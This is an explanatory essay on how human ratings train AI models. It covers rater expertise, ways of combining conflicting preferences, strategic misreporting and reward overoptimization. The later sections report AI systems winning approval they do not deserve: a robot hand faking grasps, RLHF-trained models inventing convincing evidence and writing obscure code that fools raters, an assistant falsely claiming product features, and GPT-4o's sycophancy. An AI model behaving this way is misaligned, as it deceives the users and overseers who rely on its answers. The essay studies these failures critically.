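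The lay raters often missed endorsement even when the researchers asked them to look for it. By majority vote, they spotted 18 of the 30 instances that both clinical raters had marked, or 60%. With so few instances, the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to 75%. The clinical raters also had trouble agreeing on endorsement. The average lay score matched the average clinical score about as well (0.41) as the two clinical raters matched each other (0.40), although averaging inflates the first figure. The gap was clearer on soothing, where the figures were 0.53 and 0.80.

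The lay raters may still have been right about helpfulness. If a woman writes that her brother has treated her badly, and he has, a reply that agrees with her may be what she needs. Chi and colleagues didn't measure whether any reply made anyone feel better or worse. Their lay raters had no clinical training, and because they were reading strangers' posts, they also lacked the writer's knowledge of what had happened. The study compares experts with these lay raters, not with the people who wrote the posts, who might have rated the replies differently from both groups.

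The gap was wider in the data on summaries, where *Rating Roulette* reports agreement between experts and crowdworkers of no more than 0.247 on any quality. But Chiang and colleagues report that Arena's votes agree well with experts' judgments. Both findings may be true, because Arena's visitors know what they meant to ask and many everyday questions don't need a specialist. Good agreement over a mixture of questions could still hide poor agreement on those about medication doses.

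### The case for ordinary users

Arena's founders turned to the public partly because experts were hard to recruit. Co-founder Ion Stoica said nearly all the experts they asked had declined for lack of time, according to ZDNet Korea's AI-assisted summary of *Gaming the Arena* (Hind, 2025), a paper on how the site became so influential. Another founder, Anastasios Angelopoulos, argued that the world is turning against the idea of experts as the final judges of everything, and that people without a PhD can have valuable opinions.

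Expert ratings are in short supply. For GDPval's main results, each model needed nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in all. At an hour each, that is about a year of full-time work per model. LMArena, as the site was then called, reported a total of tens of millions of comparisons, enough to rank hundreds of models and detect small differences between them.

Because experts are scarce, companies can train AI models to imitate their ratings, but this has had mixed success. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as experts agreed with one another (71%). In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), AI judges generally picked the same best tool as medical specialists but ranked the rest differently. GPT-5.5 favored its own answers so much that its ranking had a slightly negative correlation with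 the specialists'.

Angelopoulos has a good point about questions of taste and need, where specialist training gives little authority. LMArena argued that everyone should be able to contribute because people's preferences are subjective and diverse. Experts can also forget what beginners don't know. A pharmacist might approve a technically perfect answer that a father reading it at two in the morning couldn't follow.

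The father is still not a good judge of the dose, and a thousand other parents would probably miss the same error. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) concludes that users' ratings reflect their expectations of a model more than its performance. If so, telling the father beforehand that the chatbot was excellent might raise his rating of the same wrong answer.

Arena now has an Expert Leaderboard, which ranks models on questions from expert contributors. Visitors normally vote on answers to their own questions, so this may bring more subject knowledge into the ratings. But a specialist may be asking because she doesn't know the answer, in which case she may not be able to tell which response is correct.

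### Testing a rater

Planted questions can show whether someone would catch the mistake about the syrup, which a job title can't, but only if they contain the right kind of error. *RSI Arena* (2026), a public comparison of models held partly at a conference, planted pairs with one off-topic answer. Voters passed 100 of 102 such checks, and 161 of 167 in a second round. This shows that they were reading the answers, as the father was, but not that they would spot a wrong dose. To test knowledge of doses, a company needs two equally fluent answers, one that says 10 ml and one that says 4.8 ml. It should also report the results by subject, because the doctor might pass the checks on fevers and fail those on syrups.

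Jafari's psychiatrists rated no answer twice, so we don't know how consistent each of them was. Even with repeated items, a high rate of matching scores can be misleading. Someone who gives a 2 to 92% of answers would match her own earlier scores about 85% of the time even if she assigned scores at random in those proportions. It would be more informative to take an answer that C had scored 2, add a reminder that the chatbot is an AI, and see whether C's score went up. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start rating. The company could then also check the ratings against the stated approach.

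A company should also test whether a rater is willing to say "I cannot judge this". Suppose it uses items whose correct verdict it already knows, and gives one point for a correct verdict, nothing for declining, and subtracts c points for a wrong verdict. A rater whose chance of being right is p gains p − c(1 − p) points on average by answering, so she should answer only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). With c = 3 she should be more than 75% sure, and with c = 9 more than 90%. The company can set c according to how much harm a mistake would do.

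| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if c = 0 | Score if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Second rater | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 48 |

The first rater looks better if the company counts only correct verdicts. For medication doses, the second is far safer, with three mistakes instead of twenty, but someone else has to rate the forty items she declined. She has a reason to guess on those forty if the company pays only for completed ratings, or if it tells raters not to skip subjects they don't know, as GlobalLogic reportedly did.

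## How should conflicting ratings be combined?

Careful, well-informed raters can still want different things, and then the company has to decide whose view prevails. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps American high-school students apply to college. Its developer asks students whether they want answers to mention the Pell Grant, a federal aid program for low-income students. Most of the students come from well-off families and would rather read about something else. The developer trains the chatbot on these preferences, so it says less about the grant, even to students who can't see how to afford college without it.

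Suppose 60% of the students slightly prefer answer A, which leaves the grant out, and each gains 1 point of benefit from getting A rather than B. The other 40% strongly prefer answer B, which explains the grant, and each gains 5 points from getting B rather than A.

A wins the vote by 60 to 40, but B gives the larger average benefit. A gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points per student and B gives 0.4 × 5 = 2 points, a difference of 1.4. A reward model trained on the votes is fitted only to A's 60% share. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that share gives A a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and training then pushes the chatbot towards A for everyone.

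B seems the better choice, because a dull paragraph does a wealthy student very little harm. But choosing by average benefit, unlike a majority vote, requires measuring benefits on a scale that means the same for everyone. Averaging also gives the most power to whoever feels most strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

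Collecting more votes can't show which answer has the higher average benefit. If the low-income students gained only half a point from B, the average would favor A by 0.6 to 0.2, yet the vote would still be 60 to 40. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the order of average benefits, even with unlimited data. Standard training does get the order right in some cases, for instance if raters' individual differences follow the same ordinary distribution for every answer. It gets the order wrong when one answer matters far more to some people than the other answers do.

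Votes can give some information about how strongly people feel if those with mild preferences vote less consistently. If each student voted as the Bradley–Terry formula describes, with the gains above as the differences in strength between the two answers, those who mildly prefer A would pick it 73% of the time, and those who strongly prefer B would pick B over 99% of the time. A would then get only 44% of the votes, and the reward model would learn to prefer B. But consistency is a poor guide to how much is at stake, because a student may hesitate between the answers simply because she doesn't know she qualifies for the grant.

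### The voting rule inside a reward model

With more than two answers, a reward model doesn't necessarily follow the majority either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when raters differ in ways the data don't record, standard training ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule named after an 18th-century French mathematician. In a Borda election with three candidates, each voter gives 2 points to her first choice, 1 to her second and none to her last. For ratings, an equivalent definition is

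Borda count of a = the average, over every other answer b, of P(a rater prefers a to b).

Suppose the developer adds answer C, a rambling version of B. The wealthier 60% of students rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Answer B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Answer C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

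A beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote, but B has the highest Borda count, so the reward model ranks B first. When A and B were the only options, it ranked A first. Adding C reversed their order, although C is nobody's favorite and no student changed her mind about A and B.

Here the reversal helps the low-income students. If C were instead a rambling version of A, A would win with a Borda count of 80% to B's 40%. A developer can therefore influence whose view prevails by choosing which answers to show raters, probably without realizing it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of training on preferences contains some rule for collective decisions, whether or not anyone chose it.

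The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can fit any pattern, and pairs of answers that come up equally often. In practice, developers have limited data, and the model that writes the answers changes as they collect it. The proof therefore describes the result that standard training tends towards, and any particular reward model may differ from that result.

### Proposals for handling disagreement

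Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that it should guide developers in handling diverse human feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) draws on their work and lists what the theory offers, including rules for ranking, ways of protecting minorities, and theorems about what no rule can achieve. A company that knows it is running a Borda count can at least defend that choice or change it, although the theory can't establish which rule is fair. The survey cautions that some of the work linking social choice to newer training methods is still in preprints and far from settled practice.

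Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, requires developers to specify whose opinions count. A model learns to predict how each rater would judge an item. The developer then chooses the makeup of a jury, and the system returns the verdict that such a jury would probably reach. The main objection is that the choice of jurors largely determines the verdict. Suppose low-income students want a chatbot to explain the Pell Grant and other raters don't. The chatbot would explain it if seven of the twelve jurors were low-income students, but not if only five were. The jurors' votes are also only predictions, and when the model has little data on a person, the prediction may rest on her age or race. A simulated jury also lacks a real panel's claim to authority, because no one on it has decided anything.

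Another proposal is to make the least satisfied group of raters as satisfied as possible, as in MaxMin-RLHF, a method that Chakraborty and colleagues published in 2024. Suppose low-income students would rate answer A at 2 out of 10 and answer B at 7, while wealthier students would rate A at 8 and B at 7. The lowest rating is 2 for A and 7 for B, so the method selects B.

This rule ignores everyone except the least satisfied group. It would pick B even if B raised the low-income students' rating from 2 to only 2.1 and lowered everyone else's by a full point, and even if everyone else made up 99% of users. The least satisfied users might also be people who want the chatbot to insult immigrants. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that developers need a fixed floor that no preference can override, and accepts that this would rule out a great many preferences that people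 really have. A floor would prevent the insults, but someone has to write it, and it would override raters who disagree with it, however they rate.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model predict a spread of scores for each answer rather than a single number. A wide spread is a sign that something hidden, such as who was rating, affects how people judge the answer. The researchers tried this on an Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged half of the answer pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, the models scored a safe answer and a harmful one.

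| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Spread of scores, trained on both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, judging each answer by the bottom 1% of its spread | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a spread of scores helped only when the researchers also had the model judge each answer cautiously, by the low end of its range. That roughly halved the rate of harmful choices compared with standard training and lowered performance on helpfulness by two percentage points. Caution suits jailbreaks because refusing is usually right. On a question about abortion, any answer that a sizable group hates would have a bad low end, so the same rule would favor answers that say little. The spread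 shows how much people disagree, but the developer still has to decide what to do about it. The experiment also mixed two sets of instructions rather than two groups of people with conflicting values, so it is only indirect evidence about how the method would handle such groups.

A company could instead train separate models for separate groups. In the grant example, low-income students would get the model that explains the grant, wealthier students would get the one that doesn't, and everyone would be happier. But the developer has to know which group each rater and each user belongs to, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the relevant difference often isn't recorded. Ghafouri and colleagues add that it makes no sense to personalize a model for someone who has no stable preference. A model that satisfies its own group can also harm other people, as could happen if the manager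 who didn't want to hire women used a chatbot trained by managers like him.

### How much the choice of raters matters

Separate models would be unnecessary if most people preferred the same one. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected data to check this in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023, they recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples matched to the British and American censuses by age, gender and ethnicity. Each participant held up to six conversations, some on any subject and others on personal values or a controversial topic. Up to four of 21 AI models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

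The ranking of models depended on who was rating and on the subject of the conversation. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the United States, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model was seven places higher in Africa. Zephyr did well in controversial conversations but not in unrestricted ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

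Some of these regional shifts are probably noise. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random from the same population, the order of the top ten models changed considerably. PRISM's ranking also differed from Arena's, and GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM. But PRISM's participants talked more about controversial subjects than Arena's visitors did, so the difference may be due to the subjects as much as the people.

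Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose a model for everyone. They drew groups from the American sample, let each group pick the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Groups of 10 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that suited the population badly. All-male groups tended to choose worse for the population as a whole than mixed groups of the same size.

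Averages could also hide worse results for some people. Groups of 100 white participants seemed to choose slightly better for the whole population than representative groups did, but worse for participants who weren't white. A company that looked only at the overall average would have preferred the all-white groups.

No model was most people's top choice. Even the American sample's most popular model was a participant's top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

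Identity explained only a little of what people talked about, which weakens the case for a different model for each demographic group. When the researchers grouped near-identical opening messages, most clusters contained a diverse mix of people. One cluster, on whether God exists, had seven religious and seven irreligious participants. People within these mixed clusters still disagreed about the answers, so a company that sorted users by country or gender would leave much of the disagreement inside its groups.

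All participants spoke English and worked through a crowdwork site. The 21 models they rated are long out of date, so their preferences between Zephyr and PaLM 2 hardly matter now. The finding that different groups choose different winners is likely to last longer, because it depends on disagreements between people rather than on any particular model.

### How many people should rate each item?

Even a well-chosen pool of raters will misrepresent a disagreement if only a few of them see each item. Researchers who collect several ratings per item commonly take three to five and keep the most popular verdict. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) notes that this number comes from earlier research on machine learning, not from research on evaluating models.

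Suppose people split 60 to 40 on whether an answer is offensive. In a random group of five, most will hold the less popular view about 32% of the time. Three raters can't reproduce the split, because the share who call the answer offensive can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. A company that follows Coyne's advice to keep the percentages on questions of community standards needs enough raters to estimate them.

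Pandita and colleagues at the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research studied how to divide a fixed budget between more items and more raters per item. They built a simulator and fitted it to existing datasets, including social media comments rated for toxicity and chatbot conversations rated for safety. In the simulator, model A's responses to an item vary exactly as people's do, while model B's have added noise. Model A is therefore better by design, and the researchers counted how many ratings a tester would need to detect the difference.

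The best way to divide ratings between items and raters depended on what the tester wanted to know. If she only checked whether a model's most common response matched people's most common response, adding items was usually better than adding raters. For toxicity, this check needed about 2,500 ratings, and one rater per comment gave the clearest result. If she compared the full split of opinion, 1,000 ratings were enough, and 120 raters per comment gave the clearest result. For chatbot safety, checking the most common response took 1,000 ratings with one rater per conversation, while comparing the full split took 500 ratings with 80 raters per conversation. Two of the researchers conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) that one, three or five raters per item are often too few, and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten.

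At 120 raters per comment, the budget of 1,000 ratings covers only eight comments. Eight may be enough in a simulator that draws every comment from the same simple distribution, but eight real comments couldn't represent the slang, languages and subjects on a social network. Pandita and colleagues also haven't tested their recommendations on newly collected ratings, which they say they couldn't afford. They studied labels such as "toxic", so the numbers may differ when raters choose between two answers.

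A company testing whether a chatbot gets drug doses right should spend its money on more questions and a few pharmacists to rate the answers. If it wants to know how many people find a joke offensive, it should show each joke to dozens of people. It could start with five raters per item and pay for more only where they disagree, though it would miss some items that divide people but on which the first five happened to agree.

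### When raters exaggerate

A rater who knows how the company will combine the ratings may get a result she prefers by misreporting her own. Suppose five people score how cautious a chatbot should be about medical questions, from 0 to 100, and each wants the final setting to be as close as possible to her true score. Their true scores are 40, 45, 50, 55 and 80. If the company uses the mean, the setting is 54. The last rater can raise it to 58, closer to her true score, by reporting 100 instead of 80.

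The median, or middle score, is 50 whether she reports 80 or 100. If she reports less than 50, the median falls and she is worse off. She therefore can't gain by lying, and neither can the other four. A rule with this property is called strategyproof.

The median resists exaggeration because it ignores how far the other scores are from the middle, but that distance may matter. In the Pell Grant example, answer A leaves out the grant and answer B explains it. Each student's gain from getting A instead of B is either 1 or −5, so the mean of −1.4 favors B, while the median of 1 favors A. A company that wants to weigh how strongly people feel has to let them report it, which also lets them overstate it.

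Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count in ordinary reward models gives raters a reason to lie too. Suppose the table with the rambling answer C describes 100 students. B wins with 140 points, ahead of A with 120 and C with 40. If 21 of the students who prefer A pretend that C is better than B, B falls to 119 points and A wins. These students only have to click on C whenever the site shows them B and C together. A reviewer would see a slightly odd preference for rambling answers, but nothing obviously dishonest.

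The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem limits which voting rules can be strategyproof, meaning that nobody can ever get a result she prefers by misreporting. It applies when there are three or more options, people may rank them in any order, any option can win, and the rule leaves nothing to chance. Under these conditions, a rule is strategyproof only if it always follows the same one person. The median can be strategyproof without doing so because it applies to a narrower problem, in which the options lie along a line and everyone prefers options closer to her own favorite. The theorem doesn't establish how often someone could gain by misreporting under other rules, or whether she would know enough about the other votes to do it.

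### The cost of preventing it

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to AI training. One of its examples has two raters. Suppose the first cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Answer A provides half a unit of each, while answer B provides three quarters of a unit of brevity and no warmth. If both raters are honest, A wins with a total benefit of 1 against 0.75.

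The first rater now pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity. Her reported benefit from A falls to 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins with 0.75. She gains a quarter of a unit, the other rater loses half a unit, and the true total falls from 1 to 0.75. With more raters, the damage can be much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that in the worst case a single strategic rater can make an existing training method deliver almost no benefit. They also prove that MaxMin-RLHF is open to manipulation. Under that method, a group can get its way by claiming to be the worst off.

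Complete protection against strategic rating can make the results much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any fully strategyproof method will in some situation achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible average benefit, or a tenth with ten raters. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that the method must either always follow one particular rater, which goes badly if the other nine want the opposite, or always choose between the same two options, which goes badly if nobody likes either. These are worst cases, and following one rater would work well enough if the ten mostly agreed.

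Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It uses each rater's comparisons to estimate how much weight she gives each feature, such as brevity or warmth. Because the estimates are uncertain, it keeps a range of plausible weights for each rater. It then takes the median weight across raters for each feature and looks for the behavior that scores best under the least favorable weights in those ranges.

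A rater can still gain a little by lying, because errors in the estimates can shift the median. The limit on her gain halves when each rater makes four times as many comparisons. Adding raters brings the median closer to the average, but it also increases the effect of errors in the estimates. To offset this, a company that doubles its raters must also have each one make four times as many comparisons, or eight times as many in total.

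The guarantee also depends on strong assumptions. Each rater's judgment must be a weighted sum of features that the developer already knows, and the developer must be able to adjust each feature without affecting the others. The second assumption is doubtful for real answers, because making an answer warmer usually makes it longer. The proof relies on the median rater being close to the average one. In the Pell Grant example they are far apart, and adding more students would not bring them closer. The method protects best against exaggeration when people's true preferences are fairly evenly balanced around the middle.

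*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies which ways of combining preferences are strategyproof, setting aside the difficulty of estimating those preferences. Its main example is random dictatorship, in which the developer picks one rater at random and does what she wants. A rater can't gain by lying, because her report counts only if she is picked, and then she wants it to be accurate. This doesn't contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers only rules that don't involve chance.

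In the Pell Grant example, random dictatorship would choose A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. The expected benefit is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.16 points per student, which is more than the 0.6 from majority rule but much less than the 2 from always choosing B. Random dictatorship gives minorities a fair chance of getting their way, but one eccentric student could decide what the chatbot tells everybody.

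How much information a company should give up to protect ratings from manipulation depends on why its raters take part. A contractor rating emails by the hour has little to gain from changing how chatbots write, and she rarely knows what the other raters said. A participant in a public vote on how a chatbot should discuss abortion may care a great deal about the result, and may belong to a group that has agreed how to vote. A mean is probably safe for the contractor's ratings, but the company should consider a median or a plain majority for the public vote, even though neither distinguishes a strong preference from a weak one.

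## How do AI systems win approval they do not deserve?

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, using people's choices between short clips as in their Atari experiments. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the hand instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters could not easily judge depth from a flat picture, so the researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help them.

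The raters honestly reported what they saw, and training favored the movements they picked. A fake grasp looked real from the camera's angle, so it got as much approval as a real one, and it was probably easier to learn. The same method taught a simulated figure to do a backflip, which, unlike a grasp, is easy to judge on a screen. That training took about 900 judgments and less than an hour of a person's time.

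### How a rater's mistake becomes a habit

Language models can win undeserved approval in much the same way when raters share a predictable mistake, such as missing errors in confident-sounding answers. A reward model that predicts the ratings accurately will predict the mistakes too, because nothing in the data marks them as mistakes. If people like the tenant usually pick the well-laid-out answer with the wrong deadline, the reward model will probably score that answer higher.

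Training searches for answers that earn high rewards. Suppose a rater catches 98% of wrong answers on some subject, but the other 2% are worded in a way that fools her. If a chatbot writes one wrong reply, there is a 2% chance she will approve it. Now suppose it writes 64 wrong replies, and a reward model that predicts exactly which ones would fool her picks the one she sees. The chance that at least one of the 64 would fool her is 1 − 0.98^64, so she will approve a wrong answer about 73% of the time.

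The selection process finds the replies that fool the rater, even if the chatbot has no information about her and no intention of deceiving her. Reinforcement learning also adjusts the model so that it writes such replies more often.

### When more optimization makes answers worse

Reward models also make mistakes of their own, particularly on answers unlike the ones raters judged. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as a developer optimizes harder for a high reward. Having people judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons of pairs of answers, then selected answers that the smaller models scored highly or trained a language model to produce them.

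True quality rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept rising. When the researchers generated n answers and kept the one with the highest reward, a method known as best-of-n, true quality followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the selected answers differ from what the starting model would normally write. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d grows as the developer chooses from more answers. Quality initially rises at rate α, and β determines how quickly the reward model's flaws reduce the gain.

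The slope of the curve is α − 2βd. It is zero at d = α/(2β), where quality peaks at α²/(4β). Beyond that point, the answers get worse as d increases, and at d = α/β they are no better than the starting model's. The following table shows the effect for α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are illustrative values.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Reward model's flaws cost (βd²) | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
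| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.48 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.50 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula that fit best was d(α − β log d), which peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep scoring answers higher the longer they get. Optimization then produces answers longer than any that raters saw, and at those lengths the pattern no longer holds. Simple noise, like the charm in the earlier example of Goodhart's law, can't explain the fall because, as they point out, it makes progress slower than it looks but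 never reverses it.

Larger reward models had a lower β, and halving β doubles both the peak's height and its distance from the starting model. Training on more comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model acted like stopping training early. It did not measurably improve true quality at a given distance, although the researchers caution that this may depend on their settings.

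Developers can also collect fresh ratings on the model's new answers and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculate that k rounds of this would add βd log k to the final quality, if α and β stayed the same and the distances covered in each round added up to d. Retraining would help with unfamiliar answers, but it wouldn't remove ordinary noise.

Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, and measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts. The formula that describes over-optimization in reinforcement learning fitted these methods too. Correcting for the length of answers did not stop over-optimization and may have made it worse.

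More data helps surprisingly little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models, a much larger stand-in for the raters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak rose roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the peak by only about 40%. The fitted line also includes a constant, so the real increase could be larger or smaller. For the smallest reward model, the logarithm without the square root fitted almost as well.

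All three studies used an AI model in place of people. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment therefore leaves out a second source of error: people may choose answers that only appear to be what they want. A developer could catch the reward model's own mistakes by showing people the final answers, but this check can miss the second kind of error because people may approve those answers.

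### When people approve the wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using about 150 hours of human judgments. They chose two tasks where they could check correctness without relying on the raters.

In the reading task, a model was given a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words. It chose between two answers to a question about the passage and wrote an argument for its choice. A rater saw the passage and the argument and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. The rater had ten minutes to judge the program and could run it on her own test cases.

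The 35 raters for the reading task were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, rated the programs. The researchers had tried out more people and dropped those who were careless, cheated or did very badly. They paid $3 instead of $1.50 for a correct verdict in the reading task, and up to $9 instead of $1 in the programming task.

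The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, one using a general reward model based on Arena votes and the other using a specialized reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This rule imitated the raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot. Its correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between raters.

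Raters then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. Training greatly changed the raters' verdicts but hardly changed how often the models were correct.

| Task and source of reward | Increase in approval | Raters' errors, before and after | Wrongful approval, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
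| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wrongful approval here means the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. It rose by 18 to 24 percentage points. With the specialized reward model, raters were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. They also seem to have rejected more correct answers than before, because their errors rose by 15.6 points while their approval rose by only 6 and correctness hardly changed.

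The raters put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both times, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Yet 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the experiment, made more errors after the model was trained, though the programming result is less certain because it came from only ten raters.

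The raters' comments help explain the change. Both reading models invented evidence, but the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. One made-up quotation included precise statistics, which a rater cited as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so raters relied on tests instead of reading it. In one case, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its mistake was easier to find because the code was tidier.

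As a control, Wen and colleagues trained other models by rewarding only correct answers, or programs that passed all the tests. Raters judged these models on 160 of the 250 questions. The models became more accurate, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and wrongful approval increased much less than in the main experiment. In the reading task, the model chose better answers but did not argue for them any better, so raters often said they were unsure. A company that relied on approval would have preferred the models that had learned to convince people, even though the control models were more accurate.

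The control makes it hard to blame reinforcement learning in general, since the same process did much less harm with a better reward. But the experiment is limited by its small models, which had about seven billion parameters, and by a programming reward that came from tests rather than ratings. The time limits also matter, because the answer key for the reading task came from people who had no time limit, so we know that patient readers can get these questions right.

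Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it. On their own models, the detector did little better than chance. A detector built to catch planted deception may therefore miss misleading answers that emerge from ordinary training.

### What have later tests found?

No one seems to have published a repeat of Wen's experiment on the leading models of 2026. The closest later test, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), also used small models but looked at a different kind of answer. A model acted as a shopping assistant for a customer who wanted a product with a certain feature, such as 5G. The researchers varied whether the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left this unclear. Another AI model then classified what the assistant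 told the customer.

| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These figures are for Llama-3-8b, before and after training to satisfy users immediately. After training, when the assistant's own information showed that the cheapest product lacked what a customer wanted, it still told her the product had it two thirds of the time. A customer who trusts the assistant will be pleased to hear this and may rate the conversation before the product arrives.

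Liang and colleagues estimated what the model treated as true from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. After training, its claims to customers matched those estimates less closely. The researchers conclude that training had weakened the connection between what the model could work out and what it claimed, rather than simply making it worse at working out the facts.

This is strong evidence that the mechanism works in small models, but weaker evidence about how much it affects current ones. Larger models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may be harder for people to spot. Developers also combine human ratings with other rewards, such as whether code passes its tests. It would be useful to repeat Wen's reading task on a current model trained with its developer's actual mix of rewards.

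### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week by the company's own count. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the chatbot's underlying model, GPT-4o, and users soon found it strikingly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

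The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory and fresher data. Another was the extra reward, described in Georgetown Law's brief, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers such ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it also says that users can favor agreeable answers, and that the changes together weakened the main reward's check on sycophancy.

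Before the launch, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its other tests of the model's behavior also generally looked good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about changes in its tone and style. OpenAI launched the model anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

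The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The user test was a poor check on the new reward because both depended on what users liked. If users give a thumbs up to flattery, training on their ratings will produce more flattery, and the resulting model will do well in a test of whether users like it. The expert testers had a better chance of noticing the problem because they were judging whether the model behaved as OpenAI wanted, not just whether they enjoyed the conversation.

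OpenAI said in its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is a sensible change, but long-term satisfaction is harder to measure. A user can rate a flattering answer about her business plan immediately, but may need a year to find out whether the plan was good.

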